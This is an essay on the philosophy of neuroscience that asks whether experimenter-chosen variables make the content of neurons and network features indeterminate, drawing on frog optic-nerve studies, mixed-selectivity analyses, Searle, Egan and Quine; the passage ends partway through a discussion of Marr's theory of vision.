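# Whether observer-relative labels for neurons and network features make their content indeterminate

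## How a cell's label depends on the variables an experimenter chooses

Neuroscientists usually describe a nerve cell by what makes it fire. They place an electrode near the cell, vary something in the animal's surroundings or task, and check whether the number of electrical impulses changes with it. If a cell in the visual system fires faster whenever a bar of light leans left, they call it a "left-tilt cell". Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems of simple connected units inside present-day AI, name features in much the same way. A feature is a unit or a direction of activity in the network that they treat as carrying one piece of information. In both fields, the name comes from a comparison with variables the researchers chose beforehand, so the same cell can get a different name if they choose different variables.

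The choice of variables matters because researchers often treat a cell's name as more than a summary of data. They claim that the cell *represents* the thing in its name, and a representation can be right or wrong about the world. If the name depends on the researcher's choice of variables, what the cell represents may depend on that choice too, in which case there is no fact about what it represents apart from the choice. Alternatively, the cell may represent something definite that researchers can describe in more than one way.

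In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. The physical brain state that does the representing is the *vehicle*, and what it represents, a cat, is its *content*. The content settles a *correctness condition*, which is how the world has to be for the representation to be accurate. Here there has to be a cat, and there is only paper, so the person is mistaken. If the same brain state had the content "something small is moving over there", the person would have been right.

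A *label* is the analyst's statement of what a cell responds to or represents, such as "left-tilt cell". Analysts derive labels from *task variables*, the quantities they use to describe the conditions of an experiment, such as which picture the animal saw or which way it turned. A brain state usually matters to the animal because a later part of the brain, the *readout*, takes it as input and acts on it.

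### The frog's prey detectors

The frog example used in much of the philosophical literature on content comes from a real experiment. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using a magnet to move small objects across the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog. The physiologist H. K. Hartline had earlier switched small spots of light on and off, and had sorted the fibres into ON, OFF and ON-OFF types according to when they fired. Lettvin's group also wanted to show the frog things that it would eat or flee from, and they sorted the fibres into four types with quite different names: detectors of sustained contrast, net convexity, moving edges and dimming.

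The two sets of names can apply to the same fibre. A contrast detector keeps firing while a sharp edge rests in its patch of the visual field. When the light comes on with an edge already there, the fibre responds exactly as Hartline's ON fibres did. So experimenters who vary the light will presumably call it an ON fibre, while those who move edges will call it a contrast detector. Lettvin and colleagues warned that laws found with spots of light might be true but misleading.

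The famous convexity detectors do not respond to changes in general lighting. They fire when a small object, up to about 3 degrees across, passes through their field. They also respond to the corner of a large dark square, but not to its straight edge. In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response. The fibre fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The name "net convexity detector" describes these responses in geometrical terms, but Lettvin and colleagues admitted they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". Their stated rule was to name a fibre after whatever quality excites it most. That rule does not determine which name to use, because a bug near a frog looks like a small, dark, rounded thing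 that stops and starts.

The frog's behaviour gives no reason to choose one label over another either. A frog will starve surrounded by motionless food, and it will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect or a worm, including a dangled scrap of meat.

Philosophers turned this into a puzzle about content. Around a pond, flies, frog food and small dark moving things mostly turn up together, and the frog's prey detectors fire alike for all of them. That leaves at least three candidates for the content of the firing: *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. As the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, they differ in which firings they make mistaken. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the detectors fire and the frog snaps. The frog has made an error if the content is *fly* or *frog food*, but if it is *small dark moving thing*, the representation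 is accurate even though the frog gets no food. If the experimenter dangles the scrap of meat instead, only *fly* makes the firing a mistake. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will even try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which is a mistake on all three candidates.

The pellet and the meat can produce the same burst. More recording would show more precisely what triggers the detectors, including exact sizes and speeds, but it would not by itself show which responses were errors. Philosophers disagree about which were errors, and about whether that question has a right answer.

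### How researchers measure selectivity

Laboratories now use something more formal than a good eye for the right stimulus. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, describe the usual procedure. The researchers settle on some variables, record the cell's firing rate in each condition, and fit an equation that predicts the rate from the variables. With two variables it looks like this:

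r = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB

Here r is the firing rate, A and B are the task variables, and the b's are numbers fitted to bring the predicted rates as close as possible to the recorded ones. If only one variable affects the rate, the cell has *pure selectivity* for that variable. If both do and their effects simply add up, so that b₃ can be zero, the cell has *linear mixed selectivity*. If the product term AB is needed, which means that the effect of A depends on the value of B, the cell has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*. Researchers keep the product term only if it improves predictions for trials they left out of the fit.

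Many laboratories use analysis of variance, a closely related method that compares averages. A "main effect" of A means the cell's average rate over all trials with A = 1 differs from its average over all trials with A = 0. An "interaction" means the effect of A depends on B.

For this classification, Tye and colleagues require the variables to be statistically independent, meaning that knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. They also acknowledge that someone must first choose which variables are of interest. A different set will generally change a given neuron's class.

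### Two cells and three variables

A toy example shows how far this can go. Suppose an experiment has two variables, A and B, each with the values 0 and 1. That makes four conditions. Two cells fire in them at the following rates, in impulses per second. (C comes in below.)

| A, B | C | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

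An experimenter might first describe the cells using the variables A and B. Cell 2 fires at 5 when A is 0 and at 15 when A is 1, whatever B is. Its equation is r₂ = 5 + 10A, so it is pure for A. Raising B from 0 to 1 raises Cell 1's rate by 10 when A is 0 and lowers it by 10 when A is 1. No weighted sum of A and B can produce this pattern, so the equation must include their product: r₁ = 5 + 10A + 10B − 20AB. This makes Cell 1 nonlinearly mixed. Its average rate is 10 for each value of A and each value of B, so an experimenter who looked at one variable at a time would conclude that it responds to neither.

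A third variable, C, is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree (their "exclusive or", or XOR). The same four conditions can be described by B and C instead of A and B, with no loss of information, because A is 1 exactly when B and C differ. Under this description, cell 1 fires at 5 when C is 0 and at 15 when C is 1, so its equation is r₁ = 5 + 10C and it is pure for C. Cell 2 is no longer pure, because its equation is now r₂ = 5 + 10B + 10C − 20BC. The cells have swapped classes, although neither has changed its rate in any condition. Under A and C, both are pure.

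Any one of A, B and C can be defined from the other two. B is 1 exactly when A and C differ, and A is 1 exactly when B and C differ, so the algebra gives no reason to treat C as the artificial variable. Whether A or C is the better variable on other grounds is a separate question. The independence condition does little to narrow the choice. If the four conditions come up equally often, any two of the three variables are independent. An experimenter could instead make B equal to 1 on 80% of trials, whatever A is, while keeping A equally often 0 and 1. Then C would be 1 on 80% of the trials with A = 0 and on only 20% of those with A = 1. This rules out the pair A and C, but A and B are still independent, as are B and C, and those are the two descriptions under which the cells swap.

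In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to run down a virtual corridor with black or white walls, remember the colour over a gap of about a second, and then turn into the maze arm of that colour. The arms were black on the left and white on the right, or the reverse, so the rewarded turn depended on the combination of corridor colour and arm arrangement. A left turn was correct if the corridor and the left arm were both black or both white. Across much of the back half of the cortex, the team found cells that combined the remembered colour with the current view, and these cells carried more information before correct choices than before wrong ones. A cell that fired for both left-turn combinations and neither of the others would be nonlinearly mixed for corridor colour and arm arrangement, but pure for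 rewarded direction.

Linear mixing is even easier to remove by changing variables. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written praise and spoken praise. If x and y are the amounts of each and the neuron's firing rate is r = 10 + 4x + 4y, it has linear mixed selectivity. The same stimuli can be described by total praise, u = x + y, and the surplus of written over spoken praise, v = x − y. Then r = 10 + 4u, so the neuron is pure for total praise. A neighbour that was pure for written praise, with s = 10 + 4x, becomes mixed, with s = 10 + 2u + 2v. If x and y are independent and have equal variance, u and v are uncorrelated, so the result doesn't depend on choosing correlated variables. Tye and colleagues accept both descriptions of the praise neuron as valid.

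*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. The neuron appears to have mixed selectivity for those two variables, but it may be unmixed relative to the value of the action. In the simplest definition, value is size times probability, so the mixing that disappears when value is the variable can be nonlinear.

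### What redescription leaves alone

Changing the labels does not change each cell's rate in each condition, or anything that follows from the rates alone. We can plot the two rates in each condition as a point, with cell 1 on the horizontal axis and cell 2 on the vertical axis. Condition 00 lies at (5, 5), condition 01 at (15, 5), condition 10 at (15, 15) and condition 11 at (5, 15). These points are the corners of a square with sides of 10 and diagonals of about 14.1. Condition 01 stays at (15, 5) whether we describe it as "A = 0, B = 1" or "B = 1, C = 1".

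The possible readouts from the two cells are also fixed. The simplest kind, a *linear readout*, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. On a graph of the two cells' responses, this corresponds to a straight line with firing on one side and silence on the other. A horizontal line at 10 separates the conditions with A = 1 from those with A = 0, and a vertical line at 10 does the same for C. No straight line does this for B. The conditions with B = 1 lie at (15, 5) and (5, 15), and those with B = 0 at (5, 5) and (15, 15), so both pairs have the same midpoint, (10, 10). When two points are on the same side of the threshold, so is their midpoint. A linear readout for B would therefore need a weighted sum that is both above and below the threshold at (10, 10), which is impossible.

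For a linear readout of these two cells, B differs from A and C whichever pair of variables the experimenter chooses. The two rates together fully determine B, but no single threshold on a weighted sum of them can recover it.

A third cell that fires at 5 when B is 0 and at 15 when B is 1 would raise the *dimensionality* of the four points, the number of axes they need, from two to three. The points would then form a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, in which every two corners are about 14.1 apart. A flat plane can separate any corner or any pair of corners from the rest, so a linear readout could then extract B or any other grouping of the four conditions.

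The cells' labels change with the pair of variables chosen, although the dimensionality is three for every pair. Under A and B, cell 1 is nonlinearly mixed and the other two cells are pure. Under B and C, only cell 2 is mixed, and under A and C, only cell 3 is.

Kaufman and colleagues state that dimensionality is a property of the set of points, and that finding it requires no knowledge of how the activity depends on the task variables. Dimensionality does depend on which conditions the experimenter ran and which trials count as the same condition. An experimenter who never noticed B would average over it. For cells 1 and 2, that leaves two points, (10, 5) for A = 0 and (10, 15) for A = 1, so the square is reduced to one dimension and cell 1 seems to do nothing. A choice of variables can therefore alter the geometry if it discards a distinction between conditions, but not if it only replaces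 one complete description of the conditions with another.

### Monkeys remembering two objects

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues applied this way of thinking to recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three. In some blocks of trials the monkeys then watched a test sequence and released a bar if it matched (recognition). In other blocks they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order (recall). Twelve ordered pairs and two kinds of task make 24 conditions. The team analysed 237 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. Many of these cells were nonlinearly mixed. One, for instance, responded to a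 particular object in first place, but more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks.

The team asked whether a population of cells can carry information about a variable when no cell is selective for it in the ordinary sense. For a variable such as task type, they added noise to each cell's responses so that its average rate was the same for recognition and recall, while the differences between individual conditions remained. They then tested a decoder, a program that guesses the variable from the activity of the whole population, on the altered responses. With the original data, its accuracy had peaked near 100% for the task type and for both objects. It could still recover all three after the noise was added, though accuracy for task type began at chance and rose during the trial as the monkey had more to remember.

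Cells 1 and 2 above show how this is possible. Each has an average rate of 10 whether B is 0 or 1, so neither is selective for B by the usual test. But the two rates together determine B in every condition.

There are 2²⁴ ways, nearly 17 million, to divide 24 conditions into a "fire" group and a "stay silent" group. To estimate dimensionality, the team estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout could learn from the recorded activity and took the base-2 logarithm of that number, so the maximum was 24. The activity reached this maximum after the team enlarged the population with artificial cells, made by shuffling the object names in the responses of real cells. Simulated populations of pure cells with the same level of noise stayed below 8. High dimensionality does not strictly require messy cells, since a population in which each cell fires in just one of the 24 conditions would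 also have it. The team checked for that arrangement and did not find it.

The set of conditions also limited the result in the same recordings. Earlier in the trial, when the monkeys had seen only one object, there were 8 conditions to tell apart (four objects in each of two tasks), so the dimensionality could be at most 8, and it reached that maximum.

Only the recall task had enough errors to compare correct and error trials, which left 12 conditions and 121 cells. Dimensionality was close to its ceiling of 12 on correct trials and clearly lower on error trials. The monkeys' prefrontal cells still carried information about the objects on error trials, since the decoder identified both objects as accurately as on correct trials. When the team subtracted the nonlinear part of each cell's response, the gap in dimensionality between correct and error trials nearly vanished. When they subtracted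 the linear part instead, the gap remained. This is a correlation, since nobody interfered with the mixing to see whether errors followed. Which part of a response counts as "nonlinear" depends on describing the trials by first object, second object and task, but the drop in dimensionality across the 12 conditions does not depend on that description.

### How common mixing is

Few researchers now doubt that mixed selectivity is widespread. Tye and colleagues describe pure selectivity as more the exception than the rule, especially in the cortex, and place it mainly where signals first enter the sensory systems and where they leave the motor systems. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while the animals turned a wheel to centre a picture on a screen. They searched each region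 for groups of cells with similar response profiles, as would be expected if cells specialised, and found them only in primary sensory areas. By their measure, a linear readout could separate more than 90% of the groupings of conditions in every region.

The number of cells that appear to encode several variables depends partly on how many variables the analysis allows for each cell. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, reanalyzed recordings from mice that were choosing between two juices. Their earlier analysis assigned each cell at most one variable from a fixed list, so no cell could be labeled as mixed. The new analysis could assign each cell any number of seven variables, with a penalty to keep the number small, and it assigned two or more to about half the cells. The researchers caution that several of the seven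 variables were correlated through the design of the task (the value of an offer and the value of the chosen option, for instance, tend to rise together), and that such variables can produce correlated coefficients even if the cells do not really encode several variables.

Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, hold that features are almost always mixed nonlinearly to some degree, in sensory and motor areas as well as in those that deal with decisions. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found very little of it. Their monkeys saw two squares, three seconds apart, and held or shifted their gaze to indicate whether the locations matched. The two variables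 were a square's location and whether it came first or second. These interacted significantly in 35 of 404 prefrontal cells (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal cells (4.4%). The test's threshold of 0.05 would flag about one cell in twenty by chance, so the parietal figure is no higher than chance would give. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* similarly reports that prefrontal cells that carried both location and reward mostly added the two.

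Dang and colleagues also compared correct and error trials and saw no difference in the strength of the interaction in either area. This makes it harder to believe that every demanding task relies on nonlinear mixing. It does not directly contradict the result of Rigotti and colleagues, because they measured the dimensionality of a whole population over a dozen conditions, while Dang's group averaged one kind of interaction over single cells.

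Dang's group then tested other variables on the same recordings. The share of nonlinearly mixed prefrontal cells rose from 8.7% to 11.5% when the variables were location and whether the monkey was seeing or remembering a square. It fell to about the false-positive rate when the variables were location and whether the monkey got its reward. The subsets of cells differed somewhat because each test needed enough trials of the right kind, but the monkeys and the task were the same.

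## The argument from relative labels to indeterminate content

Dang's group changed the share of cells classed as mixed just by analysing the same recordings with different variables. If a cell's label also describes what the cell represents (its content), researchers can apparently change that content in the same way. One argument for indeterminate content starts from this possibility.

1. The label that a state gets depends on which variables the analyst chose.
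2. Nothing apart from analysts' interests makes one choice of variables the correct one.
3. A state's content is whatever its correct label states.
4. So nothing apart from analysts' interests fixes the state's content.
5. So the state's content is indeterminate: no fact settles which of several candidates is the right one.

Steps (1) to (3) are premises, (4) follows from them, and (5) appears to follow from (4). According to step (4), nothing singles out one content unless someone chooses the variables. This doesn't let analysts pick any content they like, because once someone has chosen the variables A and B for the two cells in the toy example, the recorded rates make cell 2 pure for A.

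### Who rejects which step

Hardly anyone disputes step (1). Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe experimenters who look for a neural signal that correlates with some variable in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take that variable to be the signal's content. They then revise the variable, the signal and the supposed computation together as results come in. The data constrain the choice of content to some extent, but the experimenters still have to make it.

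Realists about content reject step (2). They think facts about the animal or the network make some labels correct and others wrong, regardless of what anyone wants to know. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, considers activity in the fusiform gyrus, a brain region involved in recognising faces. A researcher could label it *face*, *face-like shape* or *two dots above a curved line*, because the activity varies with all three. Heemskerk argues that what the system can distinguish and what it can decode limit the possible contents, independently of the researcher. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly holds that content depends both on what produces a state and on what the system is set up to do with it.

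The philosopher Frances Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, defends step (2) for content about the outside world, which she calls cognitive content. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes this as content that observers ascribe, often because neural activity reliably varies with the stimuli in an experiment. Egan adds *fly or airgun pellet* to the usual candidates for what the frog's signal represents, and even a momentary stage of a fly or an undetached part of one. She thinks that no causal or evolutionary relation singles out one candidate, and concludes that practical considerations must. Her reasoning therefore runs partly in the opposite direction to the numbered argument, which goes from relative labels to indeterminate content. Nicholas Shea, a realist, thinks that natural facts can single out one candidate. Egan replies in *Content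 is pragmatic* that Shea's theory arrives at a determinate content only by relying on pragmatic considerations.

The linguist Noam Chomsky would reject step (3), though it looks like a truism. According to Egan, Chomsky thinks it is meaningless to ask about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly. In his view, a name like "bug perceiver" is a convenient way to sort internal structures by their role in processing, and it does not relate them to anything external. If he is right, even the best label states no content, so there is no content to be indeterminate.

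Daniel Dennett is harder to classify. He holds that a good interpretation of a system picks up a real pattern in what the system does, which is there whether or not anyone cares about it. That conflicts with step (2). But he also allows that two interpretations may do equally well, and thinks that no deeper fact then decides between them.

One can also accept everything up to (4) and reject (5). Egan seems to do this, since she allows a state to have accuracy conditions relative to a purpose. Whether this position is stable depends on what "relative" and "indeterminate" mean.

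### Three ways to depend on an observer

Interests can decide which question someone asks without changing the answer. A tailor wants a customer's chest measurement and a doctor wants the same person's blood group, but neither answer depends on who is asking. Egan treats the frog partly in this way in a reply to a reader of *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She suggests that a theorist might choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its ecological niche, *food* to explain how the signal helps it survive, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. If interests did no more than select the question, the labels would be true answers to three different questions. They conflict only when someone offers each as *the* content of the signal, because a moving lead pellet fits the third label but not the first two.

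Someone's interests can also determine which coordinates they use to give an answer. In the toy example, "A and B differ" and "C is 1" both describe when cell 1 fires fast. Suppose cell 1 does represent something, and one experimenter states its content as "A and B differ" while a colleague states it as "C is 1". They will agree on whether each firing was accurate or mistaken. The cell is classed as mixed under the first description and pure under the second, but its correctness condition stays the same.

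Finally, people's attitudes can make a thing what it is. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, John Searle (1995) calls a feature *intrinsic* if it exists independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and *observer-relative* if it exists only in relation to people who observe or use the thing. An object's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because an object is a screwdriver only if people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. As a rough test, Searle asks whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. The test needs an exception for mental states, because beliefs could not exist without believers, yet Searle counts a belief as an intrinsic feature of the person who has it.

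Step (4) requires the kind of observer-dependence Searle describes. A cell would have to represent an edge because people treat it as doing so, roughly as a stone is a paperweight because people treat it as one. The experiments with different variables show only that researchers choose their questions and coordinates, which is weaker. Geographers also choose theirs, and nobody thinks the positions of mountains depend on geographers. So relabelling alone cannot support step (2). A defender of step (2) must also claim that nothing in the animal selects among labels that really conflict, and the frog is better evidence for that than the two cells are.

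In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that computation is observer-relative, but he does not think all content is. Objects in nature might be shaped like chairs, but an object functions as a chair only in relation to someone who uses or regards it as one, and Searle thinks a physical process likewise runs a program only relative to an observer. He thinks seeing a car approach is different, because the visual experience is a concrete biological event that is about the car whether or not anyone interprets it. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues that a string of bits has no meaning without an outside decoder, whereas the brain state of someone who sees a red square could not equally well encode a green triangle. Both works reject step (2) for conscious states. Neither helps much with a single fibre in a frog's optic nerve, since Searle holds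 that a state with content of its own must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

Searle also objects to realists who base content on biological functions. In *Social Ontology* (2006), he grants that biologists discovered that the heart pumps blood, but thinks they call this its function only because they value life and survival. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, they would say that the heart's function was to thump. Realists tend to answer by defining a thing's function as the effect that causally explains why the thing is there. Searle objects that colds would then have the function of spreading cold germs, because colds would not exist if they didn't spread them. This example is less damaging than it looks, since a biologist could accept that sneezing has this function for the virus.

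### Five meanings of "indeterminate"

Suppose someone says that when the frog's prey detectors fire at a lead pellet, the content of the firing is indeterminate. They might mean any of five things, which have different implications for whether the firing was a mistake.

| What "indeterminate" means | Was the firing a mistake? |
|---|---|
| The evidence is missing | Yes or no, but nobody knows which |
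| The signal has several contents at once | Yes as a sign of food, no as a sign of a small dark moving thing |
| The signal has one coarse content, such as *fly or pellet* | No |
| The content is determinate only relative to a purpose | Yes for explaining survival, no for explaining the mechanism |
| There is no fact at all | No answer, even after someone has named a purpose |

Step (5) asserts the last of these, which is easily confused with missing evidence. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, complains of this confusion in connection with toads, which raise the same puzzle as frogs. If we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi is right about the logic, but Egan thinks that even if we knew all the natural facts, they would not single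 out one candidate content, so a realist has to name some fact that does.

A measure of ambiguity does not distinguish an interpreter's ignorance from indeterminate content either. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* treats a representation as highly ambiguous when probability is spread evenly over its possible interpretations. If *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* each get a probability of one third, the interpreter may not know which is correct, or there may be no fact about which is correct.

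A signal with several contents is still determinate. One part of the frog's brain might use the burst as a sign of movement while another uses it as a sign of food. Each use would have its own correctness condition, and the pellet would satisfy only one of them. Coarse content is determinate too. "A vehicle is coming" doesn't specify whether the vehicle is a car or a lorry, but it is true if either is coming and false if neither is.

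Step (4) comes closest to describing content that is determinate relative to a purpose. This is different from there being no fact at all about the content, because the question about the pellet has an answer once someone names a purpose.

### Quine and the word "gavagai"

The best-known argument for the strongest kind of indeterminacy is about language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker assents when there is a rabbit and dissents when there is an owl. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a momentary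 stage of one, so "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" fits the speaker's answers just as well.

The translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai", since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replied that the translator must first translate "is the same as". If the speaker's expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker could say yes even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part".

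Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Chomsky objected that translation faces only the ordinary shortage of evidence. Different theories can fit any set of data in the natural sciences too, and nobody infers that there are no facts about trees and tables. Quine agreed that translation has this problem, but thought it also has another. He argued that rival translations survive even after we have adopted a theory of nature and treat the physical facts as fixed. His conclusion that there is no fact also relied on physicalism, here the view that if the physical facts don't settle a question, nothing does.

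A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. He considers two accounts that contradict each other but fit all the same possible evidence, and supposes that one of them is true. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes that one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. For Quine the relevant facts are physical, so the choice is indeterminate only if both accounts fit all the same arrangements of physical states as well as the same evidence.

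Moore's definition helps to sort the labels. "Cell 1 is nonlinearly mixed for A and B" and "cell 1 is pure for C" are compatible, so we don't have to ask which is right. *Fly* and *small dark moving thing* conflict if the frog's signal has only one content. *Fly* and *undetached fly part* fall in between. They differ over what the signal is about, but a fly is present exactly when an undetached fly part is, so both labels count the same firings as accurate. Likewise, "Gavagai" as a whole sentence is true on the same occasions under both translations. Quine gave a second argument, about translating a speaker's entire theory of the world, to show that rival translations can also differ on which sentences are true.

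*Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) sets out one of the standard replies to Quine, which came from Gareth Evans. If "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, the translator needs a meaning for "white" that makes "white rabbit" true in the right cases. If "white" applies to all white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "white rabbit" true, because the foot is white and is a rabbit part. If it applies to the parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" works but "white house" does not. If it applies to the parts of any white thing, the brown rabbit is a problem again, since its foot is part of a white thing. Jerry Fodor added a related difficulty. Any part of a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and part of an ear, so the translator seems committed to saying that something is both a rabbit and an ear.

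Evans conceded that this does not prove that every strange translation must fail, and Williams goes on to build and test more careful ones. Even so, the reply identifies a kind of fact that can narrow the candidates, which is how a sign combines with other signs. A speaker provides many of these facts, but a single burst in a frog's optic nerve provides hardly any, so someone who wants to rule out *undetached fly part* needs facts of another kind. Moore points out that an opponent of Quine can ask why only behaviour should count, and not also facts about the nervous system or about causal relations between words and things. Realists who reject step (2) appeal to similar facts about the frog.

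### Relativity without indeterminacy, and the reverse

A ship at 30 degrees west of Greenwich is about 32.3 degrees west of Paris, whose meridian French navigators once used. Nothing about the Earth requires measuring longitude from either city. But both numbers give the same position, and the ship's distance from any port is the same in both systems. A navigator who reports this ship at 40 degrees west of Greenwich is wrong, even though the choice of Greenwich is arbitrary.

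Searle distinguishes two senses of "objective". Money is *ontologically subjective* because it exists only through people's attitudes. Statements about it can still be *epistemically objective*, which means that their truth does not depend on the opinion of whoever makes them. For example, Searle says it is an objective fact that a certain piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is epistemically subjective, although the existence of both painters does not depend on what anyone thinks.

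Mountains are the reverse case. Searle counts them among the things that exist independently of us, yet no fact seems to settle exactly where Mount Everest stops and its surroundings begin. A surveyor can draw the boundary along some contour line, but that is a decision and not a discovery. An observer with no interests whatever would do no better. (Some philosophers think that there is a sharp edge which nobody can know, in which case this is missing evidence again.)

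Relativity and indeterminacy can also occur together. If the rules of a game do not cover a ball that bursts in mid-air, there may be no fact about whether the goal counts. The indeterminacy comes from the gap in the rules, not from the fact that goals depend on people's rules, since the goals that clearly count depend on them too.

### What the last step needs

Step (5) therefore does not follow from step (4). Even if nothing fixes a cell's content independently of interests, interests and the facts about how the cell fires and what the animal does may still fix it together. A defender of the argument needs a further premise, and there are at least four candidates.

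The most direct premise is that content has to be intrinsic, so that if nothing apart from observers' interests settles it, nothing does. A good reason to want this premise is that frogs were presumably snapping at the wrong things long before anyone studied them, and by Searle's rough test those mistakes could not be observer-relative. But if content cannot depend on observers, and nothing else supplies it, the natural conclusion is that the frog's signal has no content, rather than indeterminate content. Quine's physicalism cannot replace this premise, because the physical facts include facts about people. All the physical facts together fix the value of a twenty-dollar bill, even though the physics and chemistry of the paper do not.

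Another candidate is that analysts have different purposes, which select incompatible contents, and no purpose outranks the others. That is plausible for the frog, but by itself it implies only that the content varies with the purpose. The content is still determinate relative to each purpose, much as a ship has one longitude measured from Greenwich and another from Paris. To conclude that there is no fact about what a signal represents, a defender must add that signals are accurate or mistaken absolutely, not merely relative to a purpose.

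A defender could argue instead that several candidates remain even after someone has settled on a purpose. This would be real indeterminacy, as with the burst ball, but the defender has to show it case by case. Someone who wants to explain how the signal keeps frogs alive can rule out *small dark moving thing*, because pellets do not feed frogs. It is much less clear that they can choose between *fly* and *food* at a pond where most of the food is flies. And it is hard to think of a question about frogs that would give a biologist reason to choose between *fly* and *undetached fly part*.

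The last candidate is the most far-reaching. Interests themselves have content, since wanting to explain a frog's survival is about frogs and survival. If only interests fix content, each interest needs a further one to fix its content, without end. Searle avoids the regress by treating people's attitudes as intrinsic, but this gives up step (2) for human minds, and he still has to explain what fixes content there. Quine accepted that indeterminacy "begins at home", in a speaker's own words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Searle find this unacceptable, because people seem to know what they mean in a way that no translator does. If the critics are wrong and the regress never stops, step (5) does follow, but it applies to the analysts' own thoughts as much as to the frog's optic nerve.

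## Egan's view: content as an interest-relative gloss

Frances Egan agrees that interests help to settle what a frog's signal represents, but she thinks a theorist's interests make that content determinate. She developed this position in papers from 2014 onwards and in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Egan is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that do the representing. She considers them as real as genes and thinks they have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. Her view of content is much weaker, since she thinks that what these states represent in the outside world depends partly on what someone is trying to explain.

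### An adding machine

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan explains the difference with a machine that adds. Describing it as an adder requires two mappings. A *realization function* sorts the machine's physical states into vehicles, and an *interpretation function* assigns each vehicle a number.

Suppose the machine works with voltages. They vary a little from run to run, so the realization function treats everything between 1.8 and 2.2 volts as one vehicle, *b*. It treats everything between 2.8 and 3.2 volts as another, *c*, and everything between 4.8 and 5.2 as a third, *e*. The interpretation function maps *b* to 2, *c* to 3 and *e* to 5. If inputs of 1.97 and 3.04 volts cause an output of 5.01, the machine has gone from *b* and *c* to *e*, which the interpretation function turns into 2 + 3 = 5. The machine computes addition if the same holds for every pair of inputs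 it can take:

I(R(output)) = I(R(input 1)) + I(R(input 2))

R is the realization function and I is the interpretation function. All the causes and effects in the machine are voltages, and no part of it reacts to the number 2. The numbers are useful because they match the pattern of causes exactly, so anyone who can add can predict what the machine will do. The interpretation function assigns these numbers, which Egan calls the machine's *mathematical content*.

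### From intensities to edges

Egan's main biological example is David Marr's theory of early vision. The mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how the intensity changes across the image. It first smooths out noise by replacing each value with an average of its neighbourhood, weighted by a bell curve (a Gaussian). It then applies the Laplacian, which measures how quickly the rate of change is changing.

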